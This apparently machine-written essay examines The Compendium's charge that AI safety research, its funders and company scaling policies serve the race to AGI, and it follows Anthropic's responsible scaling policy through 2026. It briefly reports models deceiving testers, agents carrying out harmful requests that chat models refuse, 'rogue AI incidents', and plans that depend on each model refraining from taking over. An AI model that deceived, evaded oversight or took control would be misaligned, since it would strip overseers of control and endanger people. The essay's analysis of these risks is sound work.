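# The Compendium's critique of the AI safety field and its call for civic action

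## The Compendium, its authors and the field they criticise

*The Compendium* is a free online document about the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi wrote it for readers who know nothing about AI, and released it in autumn 2024. Most of it explains why the five expect catastrophe. They also argue that much of the AI safety field, the researchers, policy specialists and donors who work to make advanced AI less dangerous, now serves the companies it ought to restrain. They want ordinary citizens to press their governments to stop those companies.

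The first version of the document discussed o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024, so the 2023 date given in some podcast listings must be wrong.

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues conceded when they announced *The Compendium* that few of its arguments were new, but they thought newcomers had no single place to find the whole worldview. Leahy gave further reasons for it in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (22 November 2024). He said that explanations of AI risk were scattered across blog posts and interviews, and that most of them used more jargon and philosophy than the case needs. He also wanted to "drive a wedge" and to make criticisms that others had kept to themselves, since many people who talk about AI have conflicts of interest.

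Leahy had a coordination problem in mind. He told the Future of Life Institute about a conversation that recurs in Washington, in which people from the safety movement tell policymakers that AI could kill everyone, the policymakers ask whether they should ban it, and the visitors say no. By his account, the movement includes people who want no company to build human-level AI and people who think it is fine if the right company does. The two groups mistake each other for allies, and they cannot plan together until they notice that they disagree.

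The authors call *The Compendium* a "living document" and have kept changing it. Readers soon caught errors in the first version. One footnote compared a $43,000 estimate for training GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, with a current price of $20, but the two figures were for models of very different sizes. The current price for a comparable model was nearer $250. The authors fixed the footnote, and its point that costs had fallen still held. They also corrected a claim that the world's first cluster of 100,000 AI chips had not yet started up.

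In 2024 The Compendium said that the companies "will soon have the support of nations". By March 2026 Leahy and colleagues had put the same point in the present tense on its home page, where they wrote that nation states "are getting roped in too".

### The argument

The Compendium's argument depends on a few terms. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals and principles its makers or users intend. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than humans across all domains. The 2024 summary uses *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, in two ways, once for AI that exceeds human intelligence and once for AI that can do every task a human can do on a computer. The argument requires the second meaning, which covers AI research because that work is done on a computer.

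In that summary, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. AI progress depends on resources more than on insight. Companies get better systems by spending more on chips, data and electricity, so AGI can arrive without anybody understanding intelligence. No formal theory tells us where progress will stop, and the authors therefore go by the trend, which is steeply upward.
2. AGI would lead quickly to superintelligence, since a system that can do AI research can build its own successors.
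3. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. It would not have to hate us. Humans have wiped out a great many species while busy with other things, and the authors expect AI to treat humans with the same indifference.
4. Technical safety research is not on track to solve this. The authors think that the problem demands "Nobel-prize-level breakthroughs" and billions or trillions of dollars.
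5. Current governance cannot stop the race, meaning the competition among companies, and increasingly states, to build AGI first.
6. The companies in the race have co-opted much of this research and policy work. Co-option here is the process by which work meant to restrain the race comes to serve or excuse it.
7. The public must therefore oppose the race and help to build a global system of governance that can hold the technology back.

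The Compendium's charge that the safety field has been co-opted is mostly a claim about who pays whom, who works for whom, and what they then tell lawmakers. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched could still accept it, much as they could accept that tobacco companies distorted the science of smoking. But the charge is as serious as The Compendium makes it only if the jump to superintelligence is fast and the control problem is very hard. If AI improved slowly and engineers could fix each fault as it appeared, safety staff inside an AI company would be doing roughly what safety engineers do at an aircraft manufacturer, and their closeness to the product would be an advantage.

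Someone who thinks every safety researcher is sincere could still support the call for public action, because they could conclude that only governments can end a race between rich companies. But the call also needs evidence that public pressure changes policy, which none of the reasoning about AI can provide.

Readers complained most about the argument for extinction. One commenter on Leahy and colleagues' announcement called The Compendium a good overview but could find no detailed argument that godlike AI would kill everyone, apart from the comparison with a smarter species. The authors largely accepted this. They replied that several people had told them the same, technical readers much more often than others, and that they were working on it. Another reader used the comparison to argue against them, pointing out that as humans have become cleverer they have set up nature reserves and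 even tried to bring back the mammoth.

I don't think the mammoth rescues much, since an animal in a reserve is alive but has no say in what happens to it.

The comparison gives more reason to expect a loss of control than to expect extinction. That may be enough for The Compendium's dispute with the safety field, because hardly anyone in the field thinks losing control would be acceptable.

A deeper disagreement concerns how difficult alignment is. In its first version, The Compendium argued that alignment requires much more than building a machine that follows instructions. People would have to work out what they want, reconcile cultures and religions that want different things, and get better at predicting the consequences of their actions in every technical field. One reader replied that nobody has to settle all of this in advance, because developers could align a system to a constitution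 that includes procedures for resolving disputes and making amendments.

The authors also compared humans checking AI-written safety research to preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins. Another reader expected it to be more like smart scientists reviewing somewhat smarter ones, who have to show all their work in progress. If the checkers can keep up, the field's step-by-step methods might be good enough, and the claim that research is off track is much weaker. The authors' summary sounds more certain on this point than it is, since they only "suspect" that too little time remains.

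### The field under attack

Much AI safety work happens inside the companies that build the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all employ people who train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them for hazardous abilities, or try to work out what happens inside them, which is called interpretability. Worry about AI has been linked to the building of AI from the start. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, a talk for journalists new to the subject, Justen notes that the man who did most to spread the fear of extinction from AI also helped launch DeepMind.

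The field also includes independent research groups, mostly nonprofits and university teams. METR, for example, is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. These groups can criticise a company more freely than its employees can, but they often need the company's cooperation to study a model before its release. Governments have also set up institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff test models and advise officials but cannot block a release.

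The companies have also published responsible scaling policies, which commit them to adopting stronger safeguards as their models reach stated levels of capability. The Compendium objects that the companies remain free to amend these commitments.

A few large philanthropic funders pay for much of the independent AI safety work. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Justen calls a major player and discloses as a funder of his own employer. Coefficient Giving has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The movement has led many people into AI safety.

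Leahy puts part of this field among the racers themselves. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute he sorted the people trying to build AGI into five overlapping groups:

- utopists, who believe that they must build AGI first because they are the good guys
- big technology companies, which want power
- accelerationists, who regard all new technology as good
- zealots, who would welcome humanity's replacement by AI
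- opportunists, who follow the money

He counted Anthropic, many people at OpenAI, and effective altruists as utopists. He thought that the utopists had started the race and that the big companies, which supplied most of the resources by 2024, were taking it over.

This is a coarse way to sort people. An official who tests models for the British government is not trying to build AGI, and neither is an academic who studies interpretability on a grant. Leahy did allow that some people in these circles care about the risks from AGI and want to prevent them, and the 2024 summary accuses "many" safety efforts of co-option, not all. His explanation is also less personal than his language. He said that most bad things happen for systemic reasons, including selection. In his account, a person who cared enough about the danger to refuse to build AGI would leave OpenAI or Anthropic, so those who remain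 have found a reason to stay. He would give no weight to an oil executive's opinion that climate change is a minor problem, and he treats AI executives' opinions the same way.

### The authors and their own stake

Readers can fairly ask the same question about the authors. Leahy came to prominence through EleutherAI, a volunteer group he co-founded that built open-source language models. He then founded Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ran it until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. Alfour worked there with him, and Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast episode *The Compendium* (2025) introduced both men as Conjecture researchers. Scammell and Shimi have worked there too.

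Miotti founded and runs ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence. ControlAI is a nonprofit in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely. It has drafted bills for both countries. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, ControlAI emerged from Conjecture in 2023. Leahy is now ControlAI's US director.

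Conjecture took investors' money to build AI in the name of safety, and critics have held that against a founder who condemns other companies for doing something similar. According to Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture*, the company's main research programme was Cognitive Emulation, an attempt to build AI that people can understand from the ground up, instead of taking today's opaque language models and trying to align them afterwards.

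Conjecture can reasonably be defended on the grounds that it was far smaller than the companies leading the race, and that a system people can understand and keep within limits differs from the largest model a company can afford to build. But by the authors' own definition, an emulation that could do everything a person does at a computer would be AGI, and Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that no private corporation should build AGI, at least in the foreseeable future. Either Conjecture meant to stop short of AGI, and outsiders had to trust it to do so, or it was pursuing a version of what he opposes. The authors refuse to trust Anthropic to show similar restraint.

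Leahy also said in that interview that he was independent and that his money did not really depend on anyone. Because he was the chief executive of a company with investors, this claim is most believable if it means independence from the donors and AI companies he was criticising.

ControlAI's interest is more straightforward. It does the kind of work that *The Compendium* urges on its readers, so anyone it persuades is a likely supporter. ControlAI also wants to grow. PulseAugur's *ControlAI seeks $50M yearly budget to ban superintelligent AI development* reports ControlAI's estimate that $50 million a year would significantly raise the chances of a ban within a few years. Leahy's point about selection applies here too. People who doubt that campaigning can stop superintelligence do not go to work for ControlAI, so its staff's confidence in campaigning is weak evidence that campaigning works.

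The authors could be right about the safety field even though they are an interested party, and they declared their disagreement openly and invited replies. Leahy's role has also changed. When *The Compendium* came out in 2024, he was running an AI company while telling others to stop, and since 2026 he has worked for the campaign.

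## Whether safety research and its funders serve the race

In their 2024 summary, Leahy and colleagues accuse the companies racing to AGI of co-opting many technical and policy efforts. "Co-opted" can mean that the research is too weak for the problem, that it gives the companies cover, or that it speeds up AI development. These are separate charges, because a safety method can be too weak without doing any harm, and an excellent one can still help a company sell chatbots.

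Each charge also needs different evidence. To show that the research is weak, a critic has to compare its methods with the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence. The charge that it gives companies cover depends on what they tell outsiders about their safety staff. To show that it has sped up AI development, a critic has to establish which products came out of safety work and have some idea of what would have happened without it.

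### Too weak for the problem

The first version of The Compendium criticises interpretability by comparing it to neuroscience. A complete science of neurons would not explain how a company works, and the authors think a complete account of a language model would likewise leave most frontier research unexplained.

The Compendium also criticises scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. It calls this another name for "whack-a-mole", in which developers train away each fault as it appears. It argues that this approach teaches a model not to display bad behaviour but leaves the cause in place.

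As a reviewer on LessWrong pointed out, that is a poor description of scalable oversight, because the term covers a broad collection of strategies. One of them, debate, may not work, but it isn't a form of patching. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, who may be able to spot a bad argument without being able to produce a good one.

The whack-a-mole charge fits ordinary safety training better. When one reader suggested that models carry good behaviour over to new situations, a researcher replied with three papers from 2024, one of them the researcher's own. In these papers, chat models that refused to explain how to do something harmful would often do it once developers turned them into agents with tools. The first reader answered that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused in 85% of cases, and that models did better when they reasoned before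 acting, so the weaker ones had perhaps not understood the consequences. The researcher agreed that some smarter models did better but still found the gap worrying. These results support the charge against the models of 2024, but they don't show that the fault is permanent.

The Compendium's image of preschoolers and Einsteins is about a later stage, when AI does the safety research. The Compendium argues that checking a single breakthrough would then take years. Researchers at AI companies hope never to face so large a gap. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, described their plan in an exchange with Richard Ngo (2026), formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, whose essay *What just happened?* accuses safety researchers of having driven AI progress. In Marks's version, each generation of AI has to refrain from taking over and be capable and honest enough to help its makers secure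 the next. If every generation does so, the people checking the research are never far behind the AI that produces it.

However, the steps between models may grow. Someone with first-hand experience of this checking pointed out in another discussion that even smooth exponential progress widens the gap between successive models, and that developers still rely heavily on direct human review to catch problems. Ngo adds that developers cannot measure how close a model is to taking over, so they could keep believing in the plan until it failed.

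Marks claims only modest progress. He thinks current models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They still write out much of their reasoning in words people can monitor, and they are somewhat useful for tasks that can't be scored automatically. He concedes that a lot of this was luck.

Others who know the field are more pessimistic. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, noted in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that aviation took 50 years to cut its fatality rate about a hundredfold, and that AI developers don't have 50 years. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives a rough guess that alignment work is 10–20% done and will not be finished in time. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says the company does not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

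So the defenders concede much of the charge of weakness, but they disagree with the critics about whether researchers can finish the work as the models improve. Nobody has yet tried the plan on a system much smarter than its makers.

### Speeding up AI

The Compendium says that companies can use interpretability "to advance and race even faster". The LessWrong reviewer could not see how, and the charge does look poorly supported. Even Ngo praises Anthropic's early interpretability work as good science. Marks reports that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and much of its progress illusory, so if the field deserves criticism, it is for making too little real progress.

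The case is much stronger for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Around 2018, three safety researchers, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike, each proposed a way to supervise AI systems smarter than people, and worked on RLHF as a first step. In Ngo's history, most of the later steps never came, and RLHF became central to the chatbot business.

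OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Its raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger, though Beth Barnes, another researcher, suspects that the small model had learned to produce answers that those particular raters liked. OpenAI also built WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Several safety researchers joined that project because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. A researcher from the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

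Irving moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model, Gopher, in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper presented building a general-purpose assistant as alignment research. Ngo finds this absurd because Anthropic had to create the assistant before it could align it.

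Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversation instead. Ngo doubts this because raters so strongly preferred InstructGPT. Marks accepts many of the cases but disputes the conclusion drawn from them. He says the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will make the products sell better. A critic therefore has to weigh the benefits of alignment work against the acceleration, and Marks thinks Ngo assumes the benefits are near zero without showing that they are.

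Ngo doesn't attempt that calculation, and he says he is not confident that faster progress was bad for the world. He criticizes safety researchers for repeatedly accepting arguments for what they already wanted to do. His best example is the "overhang" argument. If the world has far more computer chips than AI developers are using, a new discovery could put them all to work at once and cause a dangerous jump in AI capabilities. Some researchers concluded that faster progress now would be safer because it would use up the spare chips.

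Ngo says that people made the overhang argument for whichever ingredient of progress they were working on, and assumed that some other ingredient would hold AI back later. Several of them now take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself rapidly through better software alone. In that case, earlier progress only brings the danger closer. Marks agrees that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

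A simpler defence is that somebody was going to build this technology anyway. One of Ngo's readers pointed out that Google, Facebook and Nvidia already had AI laboratories, and that academics would have kept tinkering. If AI is coming regardless, it is better that its builders worry about extinction. This is a serious argument for employing safety staff at AI companies, but a weaker one for having them lead the work, because, as Ngo observes, the main "someone else" at each leading company was often another safety researcher giving the same excuse.

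Whether safety work speeds up the race also depends on the kind of work. One participant in the discussion cited the researcher Wei Dai's distinction between problems that companies can easily see and problems that they can't. A company will pay to fix a fault that puts customers off. A volunteer who fixes it early mostly brings the next model forward, which leaves less time for the hidden problems. Another participant objected that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to spend money on it, but not obvious enough to make the world stop until someone fixes it. That is a fair reason to do some of the work early. But the charge of acceleration still applies most strongly to research that makes today's chatbots more pleasant to use, which The Compendium says brings Anthropic steady revenue.

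### Cover, and the "Core Views" quotation

The most direct evidence that safety teams serve as cover comes from a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started there in 2018 and commented on *What just happened?*. By this account, DeepMind advised its researchers to answer outsiders' questions about extinction by calling such talk science-fiction alarmism, promising that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design", and mentioning its team of expert researchers. Changing this guidance took months of internal argument, with resistance coming from middle managers rather than the top. This is one person's recollection, but the practice it describes is clearly cover, because DeepMind was using the existence of a safety team to dismiss questions about extinction.

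Marks has considered a subtler version, in which recruiters use his research to attract people to jobs he thinks are bad for the world. He found the reasoning sensible but declined to disown the "AI safety" label, because he prefers to write publicly about technical matters and stay out of disputes between camps.

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 statement, Anthropic said it generally kept certain research unpublished because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". *The Compendium* quotes this and says it is contradicted by the release of Claude, which Anthropic advertised as pushing the state of the art.

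A LessWrong reviewer quoted the next sentences of Anthropic's statement, in which the company said it also tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publishing anything. Anthropic said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It had begun deploying Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

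The reviewer was surely right that "publish" referred to research methods. A company can sell a model while keeping its methods secret, so the sentence that The Compendium quotes does not contradict the release. Anthropic's account of its own restraint is also credible. Even Ngo, a critic of the company's strategy, credits it with not releasing Claude before ChatGPT.

But the missing sentences support Anthropic's case only for its early models. Its reason for releasing Claude was that the public already had something nearly as good, which cannot be true of a model that advances the frontier. By one account of Anthropic's early days, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to stay close to the state of the art without racing ahead of other companies. By February 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and it was one of the companies leading AI development.

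Anthropic did go from following the frontier to pushing it, despite its stated reasons for caution, and that part of the charge stands. Ngo thinks employees and outsiders could have responded better if Amodei had stated his original intention publicly. By cutting the quotation short, The Compendium makes a change of policy look like a lie and weakens a complaint it could have made fairly.

### The funders

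In their 2024 summary, Leahy and colleagues blame co-option on "the very actors racing to AGI" and don't mention philanthropists. Leahy came closer to blaming philanthropists when he counted effective altruists among the racers. Other critics have made the detailed case against the donors, and most of it concerns Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky was then engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. The siblings later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky, by then Daniela's husband, took a job there in 2025.

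Open Philanthropy said at the time of the grant that it disagreed with how OpenAI had first described the risks, especially the emphasis on distributing AI broadly. Critics on the effective altruism and LessWrong forums say that the grant gave Open Philanthropy little influence, since OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and failed. They also say that it gave the company a reputation for safety and encouraged people to work there. Some worry that it sped OpenAI up, though the money probably had little effect on that because OpenAI soon had far richer backers. The endorsement may have mattered more, though its effect is harder to measure.

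One critic argues that donors have mostly funded efforts to make safe whatever the companies were expected to build. According to the critic, groups working with the public to restrict AI got funding only recently, much of it from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The critic had also heard people say that Open Philanthropy made public advocacy harder, but offered this only as anecdote.

Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who posts as lukeprog, has answered such complaints. He said that the foundation has limited money, staff and knowledge, cannot carry out many important activities, and turns down the vast majority of opportunities for many different reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot infer its motive from a refusal. He also argued in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress comes from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. His examples included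 government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips, the draft European code of practice, and companies' scaling policies.

The two sides are far apart on that last example, because The Compendium treats scaling policies as part of the problem. A full list of grants would not settle the matter while donors and critics disagree about what counts as progress.

Funding can favour the race even when no donor wants it to. Jan Kulveit, a researcher with the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, says that his colleagues saw early in 2023 how to make language models better at acting on their own, but wrote nothing about it and worked on other things. They got almost no credit for this, and for the next two years they had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A group that had pursued the same ideas would have had results to show, while a decision not to pursue them is hard to present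 in a grant application. Funding for Kulveit's group has since grown, and Coefficient Giving is among its recent donors, so such restraint does not always put an end to a group.

Donations from AI company staff could soon far exceed these sums. One fundraising adviser told charities that more than $37 billion from Anthropic and OpenAI could be available within a year, and that they could get a share by impressing the donors and evaluators whom the companies' staff already trust. This is a forecast, and much of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI. Still, if even a small part of it reached AI safety, many independent critics of Anthropic would depend on people who got rich from Anthropic's shares, which could influence what they write even if no donor told them what to say.

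### Staying or leaving

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying "Neither company is acting responsibly". He said he was leaving the industry.

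He told Axios that he had left before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before the equity would have started to vest. That makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing, as some people do with AI companies' talk of extinction.

Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, The Next Web reports. He did not call it fake, so his criticism supports the charge of weakness without questioning the safety staff's sincerity. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private. Hubinger backed him, replying "Jacob is correct here," according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter reports that Hubinger personally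 estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10% and judged current models low-risk. He was evidently willing to say this while staying in his job.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safety research at Anthropic, also resigned. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* quotes his letter on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", a difficulty he said he shared.

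David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left the company. Digital Market Reports reported in October 2026 that he called its culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recommended such departures more generally in "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

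The advice to leave is easiest to defend for pretraining researchers like Coxon, because their departure means fewer people working on the race. But when Robinson leaves, OpenAI loses someone who documented what was wrong with its models. Leahy's point about selection is also a reason for worried employees not to leave en masse, since fewer people inside the company would then object.

Marks, who has stayed, agrees with more of Bengio's advice than might be expected of someone in his job. He thinks speeding up a favoured company is very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world. He recommends company safety teams but also independent groups and government institutes, and finds it plausible that some company safety researchers should move to those. He has little faith in staying for influence, because he expects employees to lose leverage as AI takes over more of the research.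 He values being inside because researchers who work on real products learn how models behave and can install a fix quickly. He also finds Anthropic's leaders responsive to good arguments, though he admits they could have fooled him.

Both camps cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, left, and warned the public about it. Kulveit says that if Kokotajlo had been more far-sighted, he would never have joined, and hardly anyone would have listened to him. Ngo, who also worked at OpenAI, thinks the experience taught him and Kokotajlo to deal with people who weren't being honest with them. But he doesn't recommend joining OpenAI for that purpose. He says that neither of them went there to learn this, and that most of the alignment researchers he knew there got worse at it.

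## Whether company scaling policies restrain the race or excuse it

A worried employee who stays at an AI company can at least point to the company's written promises. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The Compendium considers these policies part of what it calls the reactive framework, in which development continues until someone has shown a danger.

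### How a scaling policy works

The idea of scaling policies came from METR. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says that a policy specifies how capable a model the developer can safely handle with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous until those protections improve. According to *The current state of RSPs*, these policies are appealing because people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on how to respond to them.

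For biological weapons, Anthropic's policy worked roughly like this until early 2026:

1. Anthropic set a capability threshold. A model would cross it if it could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon.
2. Staff tested the models at regular intervals. From October 2024 they had to make a positive case that a model was still well short of the threshold.
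3. If they could not, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers, programs that scan questions and answers for dangerous content, and security against theft of the model.
4. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to hold the model back until they were.

Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own executives decide whether the evidence is good enough. Employees write a risk assessment, other employees criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide. They report the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. An outside firm checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

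The policy has changed what Anthropic does. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) says that without something like the policy, Anthropic's models would be easier to trick into helping with these weapons. Blocking such tricks took work from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment got them to cooperate. Karnofsky is not neutral, since he led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of the policy. But his account is specific, and he admits he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

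### The burden of proof

The first version of The Compendium argues that the reactive framework "reverses the burden of proof" that applies to other dangerous technologies. A drug company must show that a drug is safe before selling it, while an AI company can sell a model until somebody shows it is dangerous. Critics had already argued in 2023 that scaling policies were poor risk management.

A reviewer on LessWrong replied that the policies are proactive, because a company defines each level before any model reaches it and must have the safeguards in place when one does. Anthropic's adoption of ASL-3 safeguards supports this reply. The company acted because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, without waiting for a disaster or for proof that the risk was high, and the burden of proof ought to work this way.

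But Anthropic had to satisfy only its own executives. An outsider who wanted a model stopped could not make the company prove anything. ASL-3 was also an easy case, since Anthropic (2026) reports that it could introduce the required safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. The policy would face a much harder test if the safeguards meant stopping work for years.

### Disputed thresholds

The Compendium also predicts that people will dispute a threshold just when a model reaches it. It cites the "AI effect", the habit of explaining away each advance and reserving "real AI" for whatever machines cannot do yet. Its example, people who questioned reports that OpenAI's o1 had been deceptive, was weak. A reader objected that it was reasonable to point out that testers had induced the deception to see whether the model was capable of it. The authors promised to check. The LessWrong reviewer thought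 the whole argument had been more convincing before ChatGPT, and that the American government was now taking AI's capabilities almost seriously enough.

Anthropic's experience supports the prediction. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

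Anthropic had similar trouble with its thresholds for AI that can do AI research. Until February 2026, a model would cross the lower of two thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling this out now took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year.

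In April Anthropic clarified that the threshold referred to progress in AI overall, not the productivity of its researchers. By July it had rewritten the definition again. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

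The Compendium was right that people would struggle to agree on thresholds, but the AI effect was not the main reason. Anthropic lacked good enough tests and had a strong incentive to conclude that its models were below the thresholds. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, because crossing one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or stop. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. But this pressure is a worse problem for scaling policies than public scepticism, because it falls on the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

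### Warning shots

The Compendium says the reactive framework "incorrectly assumes" that a warning shot, meaning an accident or an alarming test result, will lead governments and companies to act together. The LessWrong reviewer had never seen anyone state this assumption.

Anthropic has since said something similar. The company had hoped to use evidence from a crossed threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. It had also hoped that by the time its models reached the higher levels, the world would "clearly see the dangers". It reports that the thresholds did little to create that consensus and that governments have been slow to act. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for a worldwide campaign to have a realistic chance.

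Later events count partly against The Compendium. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that by October 2026, after a summer of rogue AI incidents and warnings from employees, AI safety mattered much more in American politics and stronger state laws were on the way. These warning shots got politicians' attention but did not produce agreement, because people who said they were worried about catastrophe still disagreed about when a government should be able to stop a model.

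### Enforcement and revision

The first version of The Compendium calls company scaling policies "merely hypothetical mandates", because they contain no plan for governments to enforce them. METR, which defends the policies, wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and presented them as a first step. Karnofsky, another defender who helped METR develop the idea, wanted companies to try out practices that lawmakers could later require.

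Part of that has happened, as California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. But Karnofsky concedes that lawmakers have not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. Companies still largely decide what their plans require of them.

The Compendium also objects that companies can amend their policies "as they see fit". The LessWrong reviewer thought a reasonable company should revise its policy as it learns what works, since lawmakers may eventually copy that policy.

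In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic made a small amendment that shows why people disagree about scaling policies. It narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. Karnofsky thinks guarding against such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both may be right, but a safety rule does little to restrain a company that can relax it when the time comes to comply.

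### What Anthropic changed in 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Karnofsky calls the removal of the implied promise to pause the biggest change. Anthropic had described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund note that this language is gone. Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards for models two levels beyond its current ones. Protection against theft by foreign states had been a future requirement but is now one of Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

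Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the annual outside check and a way for employees to report breaches anonymously.

The new version requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explain whether the benefits justify the dangers. If a report covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, an outside reviewer must examine the full text. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it will grade itself. It says these goals are "not hard commitments".

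Anthropic still promises to delay an extremely capable model if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. It makes no such promise for a close race against careless competitors, which is the situation The Compendium warns about most. The July version says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but the company could decide against it.

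Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot make AI safe by itself. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to secure the models against foreign states by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or limiting their use so severely that the effect would be much the same.

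The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still thought the promise was binding, and Karnofsky says Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report of high risk would not alarm the public the way a pause would. Other companies may also weaken their promises without adding new reports. But Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break.

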